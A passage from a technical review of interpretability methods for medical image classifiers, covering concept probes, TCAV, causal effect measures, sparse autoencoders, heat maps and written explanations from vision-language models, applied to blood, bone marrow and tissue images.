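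A probe that passes both controls shows that the network encodes a feature, but the network may not rely on that feature. For example, a probe for the membrane would succeed on the invented urine network, which encodes the membrane without relying on it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for skin cancer classifiers in *ICON decomposition*. They inserted an artificial microscope-lens artefact into 40% of one network's melanoma training images and none of another's. When shown the artefact, both networks encoded it in their early layers, but only the network trained with it still represented it strongly in the later layers and the logit.

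### Concept vectors

A probe's weights define a direction in activation space along which the predicted score increases. This direction is a concept vector. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a test based on such vectors, called TCAV. For a yes-or-no feature, a linear classifier learns to separate the activations of images that have the feature from those of randomly chosen images, and the concept vector *v* points straight across the boundary. The researcher then calculates how the output for a class changes when the activations of an image *x* move slightly along *v*:

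*S*(*x*) = (gradient of the output with respect to the activations) · *v*

The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which *S* is positive. A random direction should give about 0.5 on average.

The 2017 paper compared these scores with the signs that doctors use to grade diabetic eye disease. At level 4, the relevant signs had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At level 1, aneurysms also scored fairly high, although they indicate a more advanced level. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, so its disagreement with doctors about aneurysms may have reflected a fault in the network.

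Most cell features come in degrees. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no classifier with a regression. For image *j* with measurement *c*ⱼ and activations Φ(*x*ⱼ), they chose *v* by least squares so that:

*c*ⱼ ≈ *v* · Φ(*x*ⱼ)

They took the derivative of the network's output along *v* for each test image, as in TCAV, and combined the derivatives into one relevance score:

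*Br* = *R*² × (mean of the derivatives / standard deviation of the derivatives)

*Br* is large if the activations predict the feature well and the output responds to it consistently. A negative value means that increasing the feature lowers the output. The team then divided all the scores by the largest absolute value, so the strongest feature gets 1 or −1.

After training on more than 40,000 patches, the network classified patches of breast cancer patients' lymph nodes as tumour or normal tissue with 92.4% accuracy. The feature measurements came from 300 patches of breast tissue in another data set, where annotators had outlined the nuclei. Without any grading by pathologists, software calculated the average area, eccentricity (how stretched a nucleus is) and Euler coefficient (which reflects holes in a shape), along with three measures of texture.

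Texture was the most relevant property. Contrast, the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a *Br* of 0.25. Texture correlation, which is high when neighbouring pixels vary together, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a *Br* of −1, so it pushed the output towards normal tissue. Graziani and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times and tested whether each feature's scores differed from those expected for a random direction. Area and the three texture measures passed on both scores (p ≤ 0.002). Eccentricity did not (p = 0.02 for TCAV and 0.30 for *Br*), and the Euler coefficient was borderline on TCAV (p = 0.01) and failed on *Br* (p = 1.0).

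These tests show that the results were repeatable, but a direction that mixes texture with something else can also pass them. The 300 patches had no tumour labels, so the team could not check whether the relation between texture and output held within each diagnosis. The relevance scores also followed the same pattern as the simple correlations between each measurement and the output, and contrast had the largest correlation, at 0.41. The paper reports neither of the control probes described above.

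Saturation also affects *Br*, which uses the derivative of the probability. That derivative equals the derivative of the logit times *p*(1 − *p*), which falls from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to 0.018 at a logit of 4. A feature's *Br* therefore depends partly on how many test images have probabilities near 0.5.

### How correlated features tilt the direction

Correlated features can give a high TCAV score to a feature that the network ignores. The urine network had a weight of 0 on *h*₁ (irregular membrane) and 4 on *h*₂ (dark nucleus), and the two features had a correlation of 0.72. Suppose now that *h*₁ is less precise, so that half its variance is noise. The best weighted sum for predicting the membrane score is then:

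predicted membrane score = 0.325 × *h*₁ + 0.486 × *h*₂ + constant

Darkness gets the larger weight because it helps compensate for the noise in *h*₁. The logit changes by 0 × 0.325 + 4 × 0.486 = 1.94 along this direction for every cell. The TCAV score for an irregular membrane is therefore 1.0, although the logit does not depend on *h*₁.

A probe's *R*² should be compared with how well the other feature scores predict the same grade. The probe's *R*² for the membrane is 0.67 here, but darkness alone would give 0.52, so a network that encoded darkness and not the membrane could still score fairly high.

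Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, found the same error in a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its answer, but the TCAV score for colour was still 1.0.

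They proposed measuring the effect of changing the feature in the image:

CaCE = average output with the feature set to present − average output with the feature set to absent

Everything else in the image has to stay the same. CaCE was zero for the coloured bars, and it would also be zero for the membrane in the urine example. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes CaCE as measuring a causal relationship and TCAV as measuring an associative one. This slightly understates what TCAV measures, since the derivative does show how the output changes when the activations change. The association comes from the direction, which is named after one feature but may represent several.

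CaCE is an average, so it can be zero if a feature raises the output in half the cells and lowers it in the other half. The greater difficulty is producing the images. *Cause and Effect* (2021) argues that the method needs either highly controllable data or a very accurate image generator. Goyal and colleagues trained their generator on the classifier's own training images, and they acknowledge that it can pick up the same correlations as the classifier, such as adding cars when it is supposed to add bicycles.

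Researchers can also reduce the tilt without editing images. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024) call a concept vector entangled if it also separates images with and without some other concept. They recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts and repeating the analysis in several layers. In a melanoma classifier, they found that entangled concepts made the TCAV results impossible to interpret, and that the choice of comparison images could change what a vector meant. They list later work by Graziani's group among the studies that would have benefited from this check.

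A researcher can use expert scores to choose comparison images that match on the other features. If the urine probe uses only cells with dark nuclei, *h*₂ is the same in all of them and cannot help to predict the membrane. The direction then depends on *h*₁ alone, and the derivative is correctly zero. However, only 7 of the 50 cells with dark nuclei have smooth membranes, so the study needs many more cells.

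Rane and colleagues instead analyze all the features and the diagnosis together. Their method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among them, assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor, and reports how much remains unexplained. They tested it on simulated images with known feature contributions. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant features rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant features grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance that ICON assigned to them hardly changed. They also tested a skin cancer network trained on images without the microscope artefact, using test images in which the artefact had a correlation of up to 0.94 with melanoma. The probe assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, while ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers.

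ICON's rule for shared variance could mislead when experts score some features less reliably than others. If pathologists grade chromatin consistently but nuclear size poorly, chromatin may look like the stronger contributor and receive variance that belongs to size. There is also little reason to prefer ICON for the logit itself, because an ordinary regression on all the features was slightly more accurate in the simulation, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

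### Features that the network supplies

Probes and concept vectors start from the experts' list, but researchers can also work in reverse, by finding patterns in the activations and asking experts to name them. In an early example, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, had two radiologists and a medical physicist examine the image patches that most strongly activated individual filters. The experts annotated 134 filters from four networks. Many filters matched terms in BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for mammograms, although the training labels only marked whether cancer was present. Others responded to a mixture of masses and calcifications, or to patterns with no clear connection to breast cancer. The title describes the patterns as "used" by the networks, but the researchers did not test this by switching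 off filters and checking whether the output changed.

Mixtures are common, and *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) gives them as the reason for using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites each set of activations *x* as a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs *x* from *z*. Its training minimises:

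reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the numbers in *z*)

The second term keeps most of the list at zero, which encourages each remaining entry to represent one recognisable pattern. Some versions instead fix how many entries can be nonzero.

In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on 41,906 images of single blood cells, expanding the 768 activations of a foundation model into 49,152 entries. A specialist with about 15 years' experience reviewed 50 of the strongly active entries and found that they covered various meaningful features of cell appearance. One pair of entries, for example, picked out the granules of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in several data sets.

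The team then counted how often each entry was active in a patient's cells and used the counts to distinguish four genetic subtypes of leukaemia and healthy donors. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83, about the same as for a full neural network. For two of the subtypes, experts looked at the 50 entries most typical of each. They recognised 32 of the 50 as specific to the subtype in one case, but only 10 of the 50 in the other. Many of the entries that separated the subtypes therefore had no obvious match among the features experts use.

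The leukaemia result comes from a new classifier built on the counts, so it doesn't show what an existing classifier relies on. The names are also provisional, because experts chose them by looking at the images that activated each entry most strongly. An entry that responds most to heavily granulated cells may not track the degree of granulation in ordinary cells. Correlating the entries with graded attributes, such as those in WBCAtt, would test whether they do.

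Removing entries from a working classifier comes closer to a test of reliance. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, did this for prostate cancer, where pathologists grade the arrangement of glands as pattern 3, 4 or 5. They used outlines that three pathologists had drawn on each tissue sample to name 69 of 2,048 entries after types of gland and other growth patterns. A grading network received all 2,048. The team set the named entries for one pattern to zero and counted how many areas the network still assigned to that pattern:

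| Pattern | Named entries removed | Change in areas assigned, all 506 test slides | Same, 100 slides | 20 random removals, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The network clearly relies on these entries, but the comparison with random removals exaggerates their importance. The random sets matched the named ones in number and in how often they were active, but not in strength. In areas that the network assigned to a pattern, the 69 named entries supplied around 40% of its weighted input and the other 1,979 supplied the rest. Removing 16 random entries therefore probably took away much less input than removing the 16 for pattern 3. Random sets with the same total input would be a fairer control.

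It is also less clear that the network relies on the visible feature an entry is named after. Only 3 of the 12 entries for solid tumour groups were more closely associated with solid groups than with any other type, and many of the 12 also belonged to the set for cords of tumour cells. Setting the 12 entries to zero removes all the information they carry, which could include nuclear detail. The same procedure would suit a cell classifier if pathologists' grades for membrane or chromatin replaced the gland outlines. *SCALE* (2026) instead uses sparse entries as targets for generating altered slides.

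A concept bottleneck model predicts a score for each named feature and calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone, so no removal test is needed to show that the diagnosis relies on them. However, the model may have learned to predict the membrane score, for example, from the stain rather than the membrane. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which some bottleneck models predicted a concept using parts of the image far from the relevant object. A bottleneck model is also a different classifier, so it cannot show what an existing one relies on.

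### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what experts would say, and faithful if it describes what the classifier relies on. Two studies measured how well explanations agreed with pathologists, and both contain evidence that this agreement can change while the classifier stays the same.

*Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that represents tissue as a graph, with a point for each cell and lines between neighbours. The network classified 4,391 regions of breast tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. Three pathologists ranked nuclear size, shape, shape variation, density and colour by their importance for telling each pair of classes apart.

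Four explanation methods then assigned an importance to every nucleus. The team took the 5 to 50 most important nuclei in each region, measured the five features with software, and calculated how far apart the two classes were on each one. The correlation between these five distances and the pathologists' ranking was the measure of agreement:

| Explanation method | Benign or atypical | Benign or malignant | Atypical or malignant |
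|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer (searches for a small set of cells that preserves the prediction) | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GraphGrad-CAM (uses gradients) | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| GraphGrad-CAM++ (a variant) | −0.01 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| GraphLRP (traces the output back through the layers) | −0.15 | −0.49 | −0.23 |
| Nuclei chosen at random | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.18 |

With only five features, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these values is distinguishable from zero on its own. All the methods explained the same network, so differences between the methods must account for the range from −0.49 to 0.58. Jaume and colleagues rate GraphGrad-CAM++ best for agreement with pathologists, but if the network relied on a feature pathologists consider minor, the method that explained it most accurately would have scored badly.

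The measure also does not isolate which feature made a nucleus important. Malignant nuclei tend to be large, so even if a method selected nuclei for their chromatin, their sizes could still differ between the classes.

Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, measured agreement on a larger scale. Their benchmark, MorphoRecoveryBench, has seven classification tasks in six organs. For 11 of the classes, the team compiled a short description of the defining appearance from the literature, and a pathologist checked it. An explanation method must produce its own description from a trained classifier. A language model compares the two descriptions and calculates an F1 score from the share of the explanation's claims that are correct and the share of reference features that the explanation recovers.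 The model's scores correlated with a pathologist's at 0.87 on 47 explanations.

All the methods used the same 989 terms, such as "signet ring cell", and a model that places images and text in a shared space. Dense attribution scores every term by its similarity to the image. Sparse attribution looks for about 25 terms that together reconstruct the image's position in that space, so selecting one term makes similar terms less likely to be selected.

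| Method | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Random terms | 0.09 |
| Dense attribution | 0.11 |
| Dense attribution, 25 highest terms only | 0.31 |
| Sparse attribution for each small tile | 0.47 |
| Sparse attribution for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

Dense attribution was not significantly better than random terms, but SCOPE, the team's own method, recovered cell features. For oligodendroglioma, a brain tumour, it listed round, uniform cells with clear cytoplasm, pale halos around the nuclei and "salt-and-pepper" chromatin.

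SCOPE divides the classifier's logit into contributions from the terms:

*z* = *u*₁(*c*₁ · *w*) + *u*₂(*c*₂ · *w*) + … + ρ + *b*

Here *u* is the amount of a term in the slide, *c* is the term's direction in the shared space, *w* and *b* are the classifier's weights and constant, and the remainder ρ is whatever the terms leave out. According to the paper, the sum is exact for any choice of amounts because ρ makes up the difference. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that it includes the right terms.

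The best evidence of faithfulness comes from dropping ρ, which turns the classifier into a concept bottleneck. This lowered the mean AUC by only two points, to 0.93, so the terms together retain most of what the classifier needs to rank the slides. It is less certain that each term means what its name suggests. "Clear nucleus" and "corps rond" (an abnormal skin cell) have almost identical directions in this shared space, so a contribution labelled "clear nucleus" in a thyroid classifier would need checking.

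The F1 score cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to the classifier. When Lazard and colleagues added terms from the reference descriptions to the list, the mean F1 rose by 5 points, and by 22 points for one type of liver cancer. The classifier had not changed, because SCOPE explains a classifier after training. A program that copied the textbook without using the classifier would get a nearly perfect score. The team presents its explanations as hypotheses for experts to validate, and plausible explanations are useful for that purpose.

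A classifier with a known fault would be a better test. Rane's team made such classifiers by inserting an artefact into a chosen share of the melanoma images. If a tissue classifier relied on an inserted pen mark, a faithful explanation would include the mark and get a low F1, while an explanation that listed the tumour's textbook features would be wrong but get a high F1.

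## Do heat maps and written explanations show which cell features were used?

A heat map colours the regions of an image that most affected a classifier's output. It can show that the output depended on the nucleus, but usually not whether the nucleus's size, outline or chromatin mattered. A written explanation can mention the chromatin, but it may repeat a textbook description of the cell type instead of describing the features that affected the output.

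### How to make a heat map

Occlusion mapping is the simplest method. A program records the logit for the whole image, covers a small square with a uniform colour, and records the logit again. The importance of the square is the drop:

importance of square *s* = *z*(whole image) − *z*(image with *s* covered)

The program repeats this until it has covered every part of the image, then colours each position by how much the logit dropped when that position was covered. If covering the nucleus of a malignant cell lowers the logit from 2 to −2, the nucleus has an importance of 4.

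A very small square may leave enough of the nucleus visible that the logit stays the same, while a large one also hides neighbouring structures. If an image contains two abnormal cells and either is enough for the diagnosis, covering one changes little, so the map may leave both unmarked. The square also adds edges that real cells don't have, and these can change the logit by themselves.

Gradient-based methods cover nothing. They calculate how the output would change if the activations or pixels changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a widely used version, starts from the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of small grids *A*₁ to *A*ₖ, one for each learned pattern. It takes the derivative of the logit with respect to every position in a grid and averages these derivatives to get the grid's weight α. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

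map = max(0, α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + … + αₖ*A*ₖ)

Finally, the program stretches the result over the original image, which creates the smooth outlines in published maps. Many standard networks reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each square of the map covers 32 by 32 pixels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the logit among the activations that produced it, then works backwards through the layers to the pixels. Each activation *a*ⱼ receives a share of the relevance *R*ₖ of every unit *k* that it feeds, in proportion to its contribution:

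*R*ⱼ = sum over *k* of (*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / sum over *i* of *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ) × *R*ₖ

In the basic version, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A pixel with positive relevance supports the class, and one with negative relevance counts against it.

In the invented urine network that relies on darkness, this method correctly assigns all the relevance in the last layer to *h*₂ (dark nucleus) and none to *h*₁ (irregular membrane). But the final map shows only how much relevance each pixel received, not which property of the nucleus it came from.

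### Features that share a place

The two invented urine networks could have nearly the same heat map. One relies on how dark the nucleus is and the other on its outline. Covering the nucleus with a pale square removes both features, so both maps mark the nucleus.

A finer map would help a little. The network that relies on the membrane should respond most at the rim of the nucleus, and the one that relies on darkness should respond across the interior. But enlarging a nucleus also changes the pixels at its rim, so a marked rim could mean that the network uses either size or outline. Marks across the interior are also ambiguous, because the network could be using either darkness or chromatin texture.

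Heat maps are more informative about features that occupy a distinct part of the cell. In *Evaluation of deep learning training strategies*, Glüge, Balabanov and colleagues (2024) applied Grad-CAM to a network that sorts bone marrow cells into 21 types. One type contains bundles of Auer rods, needle-shaped inclusions in the cytoplasm that point to a particular leukaemia. In correctly classified examples of this type, the maps highlighted the part of the cytoplasm containing the rods. In correctly classified basophils, a type of white blood cell, they highlighted the purple granules.

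The network's classification differed from the experts' label for 40 of the 88 basophils in the test set. In some of these images, the heat map marked the nucleus, and the team suggests that the network may have mistaken grainy chromatin for granules. In others, the experts had mislabeled the cell and the network had classified it correctly.

These maps are fair evidence that the network's output depended on something in the cytoplasm. They don't show whether the rods' shape or colour mattered, and the team judged selected examples by eye.

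### Bone marrow: known signs, missing granules and normal-looking cells

Eckardt and colleagues used occlusion maps to study networks that diagnose myelodysplastic neoplasms (MDS), formerly called myelodysplastic syndrome. Their images came from 463 patients with MDS, 1,301 with acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) and 236 healthy bone marrow donors. Each image showed a field of many cells and was labelled only with the diagnosis, so experts did not have to grade individual cells for training. The team trained separate networks to distinguish MDS from healthy marrow and MDS from AML.

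| Comparison | Accuracy, original cohort | AUC, original cohort | Accuracy, external MDS patients | AUC, external MDS patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS or donor | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MDS or AML | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

At least three haematologists assessed the maps for each image. The maps marked cells, mainly their nuclei, and not background. The marked areas included several recognised signs of dysplasia, the abnormal appearance of cells in MDS, such as clumped chromatin, nuclei with faulty lobes and double nuclei. The maps did not mark missing granules, another recognised sign. They also marked nuclei in some cells that the haematologists considered normal.

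Eckardt and colleagues conclude that the networks responded to subtle changes that human observers cannot quantify. This is possible, but there are other explanations. The paper also gives no counts for the haematologists' judgements, so readers cannot tell how often the maps marked normal-looking cells or how much the haematologists agreed.

A normal-looking cell can be useful evidence even if it has no hidden abnormality. In AML, immature cells called blasts crowd the marrow, so a healthy maturing cell favours MDS when the only choices are MDS and AML. Covering its nucleus hides the cell's type, so the classifier's output for MDS should fall.

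Two other results fit this explanation. When the team trained a network to separate AML from only the MDS cases with increased blasts, the AUC was 0.85 instead of 0.99, although the smaller number of MDS images may account for part of the difference. The main network also had an accuracy of 0.95 for AML with myelodysplasia-related changes, where dysplasia is common. A network that relied on dysplasia alone should have confused many of these cases with MDS.

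This explanation doesn't work for the comparison with donors, whose marrow is full of healthy maturing cells. Staining could explain the maps in that comparison. Nuclei take up a lot of dye, so if the network relied on a difference in stain, its maps could mark nuclei in normal and abnormal cells alike. The blank background makes a shortcut outside the cells unlikely, but the network could still be using the colour of the nuclei as a shortcut.

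The external test cannot rule this out either. It used images of 50 MDS patients from a laboratory in Munich, but the AML and donor images still came from the original cohort. Every Munich image therefore showed MDS, and a network that labeled all Munich images MDS because of their stain would have classified them all correctly. The test shows that the networks rarely missed MDS in the Munich images, but measuring false alarms there would require images of donors and AML patients from Munich.

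The missing granules also have several explanations. Eckardt and colleagues suggest that some signs of dysplasia were too rare in the training images for the networks to learn. Citing outputs close to 1.0, they also suggest that the networks were confident enough to choose a class without evaluating every sign. But a convolutional network processes the whole image each time. Other signs can keep the output high when a square hides one of them, and saturation makes the change in output even harder to see in a map based on probabilities.

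More fundamentally, occlusion mapping is poorly suited to detecting reliance on a feature that is absent. Suppose granules in a neutrophil lower the network's logit for MDS. In a neutrophil without granules, covering the cytoplasm hides no granules, so the logit stays the same and the map leaves the area unmarked. The network still relies on granules, because adding them would lower the logit. Maps of donor images would be more likely to show this reliance, because covering a normal neutrophil's granules should lower the output for "donor".

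### Comparing attention and heat maps with experts' marks

Some networks calculate a weight for each cell as part of the diagnosis. Hehr, Sadafi and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI identifies diagnostic cells of genetic AML subtypes*, compared these weights with an expert's judgement. Their network received several hundred blood cells from each person and combined the cells' activations *h* into one list:

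patient's activations = α₁*h*₁ + α₂*h*₂ + … + αₙ*h*ₙ

The weights α, called attention, are positive and add up to 1, so a cell with a higher weight contributes more to the combined list. The training labels came from genetic tests, so using them was not circular.

The data came from 129 patients, each with one of four genetic subtypes of AML, and 60 healthy people. The network separated patients from healthy people without error and recognised 21 of the 24 patients with acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a subtype that can cause fatal bleeding. An expert then labelled 1,983 cells from four patients, one with each subtype, without knowing which patient each cell came from.

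In the patient with promyelocytic leukaemia, the expert considered 89% of the cells in the top quarter by attention relevant to diagnosing AML. In the bottom quarter, 77% were healthy or unrelated to AML. These figures describe only one patient, and the team had chosen all four patients partly because their samples were good and the network had classified them correctly.

Some of the agreement also comes from the network's design. Another network, trained on more than 300,000 cells that experts had sorted into types, first converted each cell into activations. The attention network was then trained on genetic labels alone, but the activations it received already reflected the experts' categories.

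A cell with high attention does not necessarily determine the diagnosis, because a cell's effect also depends on its activations. In healthy people, the network associated some of the highest-attention cells with one of the leukaemia subtypes but still classified the person as healthy. For another subtype, some high-attention cells were lymphocytes, which Hehr and colleagues had not expected. Attention also selects whole cells, so even perfect agreement with an expert would not show which feature of a cell mattered.

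Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, mapped regions within individual cells. They adapted Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and two information-bottleneck methods to multiple instance learning networks. An information-bottleneck method adds noise to the activations or to the image itself, and searches for the areas that must stay free of noise for the network to keep its prediction. The map marks those areas.

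An expert marked the relevant structures in a small number of cells. For two of the cells shown in the paper, all four methods matched the expert's marks. For the others, the methods marked different regions and only sometimes matched the expert's marks. The comparison was by eye, so the paper has no measurement of how much the marked areas overlapped.

The methods also differed on the other data set, which had 72 patients with AML and 34 with promyelocytic leukaemia. Grad-CAM usually marked the nucleus but sometimes the border of the image, while one bottleneck method also marked the surrounding red blood cells. The network had learned something, since its AUC was 0.75, but its accuracy was 0.65, slightly below the 0.68 it would get by always choosing the larger group. For a network this weak, a perfect match between a map and the expert would be some reason to doubt the map.

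In *Analysing cerebrospinal fluid with explainable deep learning*, Schweizer, Seegerer and colleagues report agreement on the labels, not on the heat maps. Cerebrospinal fluid surrounds the brain and spinal cord, and the team trained four networks to sort the cells and other objects in it into 15 categories. On 511 test cells, the networks' combined labels agreed with a reference technician's at 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Seven neuropathologists averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.56 to 0.81.

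Even this comparison slightly favours the networks. The technician had clinical information that the neuropathologists lacked. Pathologists from the technician's centre also agreed more closely with each other (0.74) than those from other centres did (0.63), which suggests that centres define some categories differently. The networks had learned from slides at the technician's centre, so they may have picked up its conventions.

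The team judged the heat maps from selected examples. In correctly classified cells, relevance propagation marked structures that experts also use, such as segmented nuclei, iron deposits and bubbles in the cytoplasm. The maps of misclassified cells are more useful because they suggest what went wrong. For example, three of the four networks misclassified a dividing cell as one that had taken up iron from old blood, and their maps marked a deposit lying outside the cell. The fourth network classified the cell correctly, and its map showed the same deposit as evidence against the correct class. A researcher could test whether the deposit caused the errors by removing it from the image.

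### Checking whether a heat map describes the network

Agreement with an expert is a poor test of a heat map, because a map can mark the nucleus simply by highlighting the darkest object in the image. A basic check is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and make the map again. If the map hardly changes, it depends more on the image than on what the network learned.

Sadafi and colleagues used two other checks. The deletion test blackens an image's pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. The insertion test starts with a black image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so the output should rise quickly if the ranking is good.

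The remove-and-retrain test removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image and trains a new network on what is left. The new network's accuracy should fall further than when the same number of pixels is removed at random.

No method was best throughout. Grad-CAM did best on the smaller data set in both kinds of test. On the larger data set, a bottleneck method and relevance propagation did best in the deletion and insertion tests. The paper is inconsistent about how relevance propagation did in the retraining test. It describes the method as one of the best on the larger data set in one place and as similar to random removal in another.

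Both kinds of test have weaknesses on cell images. Blackening pixels produces images unlike any in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason. Retraining avoids this problem but tests a different network. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels contained information about the diagnosis that the new network could not find elsewhere, but the original network may not have relied on them.

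Removing a nucleus can also leave a hole of the same shape. The new network can detect the nucleus's size and outline from the hole, so its accuracy may hardly fall even if the original network relied entirely on those features.

Researchers can also test heat maps on classifiers with a planted artefact, such as the ones Rane's team made, because a good map should mark the artefact.

### Explanations in words

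Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text, so a user can ask them which features mattered. In *Illusion of competence*, Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026) asked several models to classify 549 blood cells of 11 types. After each answer, the model had to distribute 100 points among 19 listed features according to how much each had contributed to its decision.

All the models gave many points to nuclear shape. Some other choices were sensible, such as nuclear segmentation for segmented neutrophils and cell size for platelets, which are tiny. But the models did not consistently give importance to granules in eosinophils, even though granules are central to how experts identify these cells. They also treated nucleoli as important for platelets, which have no nucleus and therefore no nucleoli.

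The averages include only correct answers, and there were few of those. Without extra training, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.22 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.24, compared with 0.09 for random guessing. Llama 3.2 scored 0.10, so many of its correct answers were probably luck. The points for wrong answers could also have shown whether a model that mistook a monocyte for a neutrophil listed the features of the cell in the image or those of a typical neutrophil.

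Nobody checked whether the points matched what the models relied on. A model that has just written "segmented neutrophil" can give segmentation many points based on general knowledge of neutrophils. A simple control would be to supply the name of the cell type without an image and ask for the points again. If the distribution stays the same, the points contain no information about the particular cell.

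Kukuljan and colleagues also collected written explanations from a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 200 images of each cell type. This version was much more accurate, with an F1 score of about 0.74. An expert rated 55 explanations for correct answers and 55 for wrong ones on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (misleading). The mean rating was 1.1 for correct answers and 2.8 for wrong ones, and 30% of the explanations for wrong answers were poor or misleading. One explanation described a kidney-shaped nucleus as segmented. The team concludes that the model often described the cell type it had predicted rather than the cell in the image.

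The excellent ratings are weak evidence that the model described what was visible. A textbook description of an eosinophil fits most eosinophils, so it will get a good rating whenever the answer is correct. Even for wrong answers, a textbook description can be mostly accurate, because the model usually confused similar cell types. The expert was not told which answers were correct, but she had classified each cell herself before reading the explanation, so she could often have noticed a wrong answer.

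The poor ratings are also ambiguous. If the model internally represented the kidney-shaped nucleus as segmented, that error could have caused the wrong classification. The explanation would then be faithful even though it described the cell incorrectly.

The models' stated confidence was no more useful. Its correlation with correctness was between 0.002 and 0.05 for the three models without extra training, and 0.20 for the trained GPT-4o. The trained GPT-4o's stated confidence had almost no relation to the expert's ratings of its explanations.

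*HemBLIP* trained small vision-language models to describe blood cells, then compared each feature they described with the expert labels. The trained models described chromatin texture correctly in 53% to 59% of cells from the original sources, but in only 31% to 32% of cells from other sources. For one version, accuracy on nuclear shape fell from 77% to 8%.

The same version gave the correct diagnosis for 79% of cells from the original sources but the correct chromatin texture for only 53%. If these figures cover the same cells, at least a quarter of the descriptions had the correct diagnosis but the wrong chromatin texture. In those cases, the stated texture is unlikely to be the reason for the correct diagnosis.

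Asking for the description before the diagnosis could give it more influence on the diagnosis, because the model then has the description as input when it answers. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried this on 78 blood smear images. Asking for the description first raised accuracy by 8% to 12% for the best models, which had reached 61.5% and 64.1% with a direct question. The improvement suggests that writing the description affected the answer. To test whether a particular feature mattered, a researcher could change "segmented" to "kidney-shaped" in the description and see whether the diagnosis changes.

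Kukuljan's and Yang's teams both published in 2026, but they tested models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, that were already available in late 2024. Newer models do better on some other medical images. *Performance of multimodal large language models* (Lu, Cheng and Gopalan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.1 correctly answered 75.5% of 208 exam questions from the images alone, and almost half of these questions showed tissue under a microscope. That figure covers only the model's answers, not its explanations.

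*AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* is closer to the question because it compares models' accuracy with and without the images, and radiologists rated the written findings. Adding the images produced no statistically significant improvement in GPT-5.1's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro used the images better, and few of its findings received poor ratings, which suggests that it based them more on the images than on the wording of the questions. These were radiology images, so the result may not carry over to blood cells. It would be easy to run the same comparison on blood cells by withholding the cell image, or replacing it with an image of a different cell type, and checking whether the explanation changes.

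## What happens to the output when one cell feature is changed?

A researcher can test directly whether a classifier relies on chromatin texture by smoothing the chromatin in an image of a cell and checking whether the classifier's logit changes. The nucleoli, stain and diagnosis are the same for both images, so they cannot explain a change in the logit, although they could explain a correlation between chromatin texture and the logit across different cells. This reasoning holds only if the edit changes nothing but the chromatin, and most ways of editing a cell alter more than one feature.

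### Measuring the effect

The effect of a feature is the change in logit per step of the expert score, averaged over cells. Edits rarely move every cell by exactly one step, so the calculation uses two averages:

effect = (average change in logit) / (average change in expert score)

If smoothing lowers the average chromatin score from 2.4 to 0.9 and the average logit from 3.0 to 1.5, the effect is 1 logit per step in the chromatin score. Calculating a ratio for each cell would mean dividing by zero whenever a rater gave the same grade before and after the edit. As with CaCE, opposite effects in different cells can cancel out in the average, so the individual logit changes are worth plotting too.

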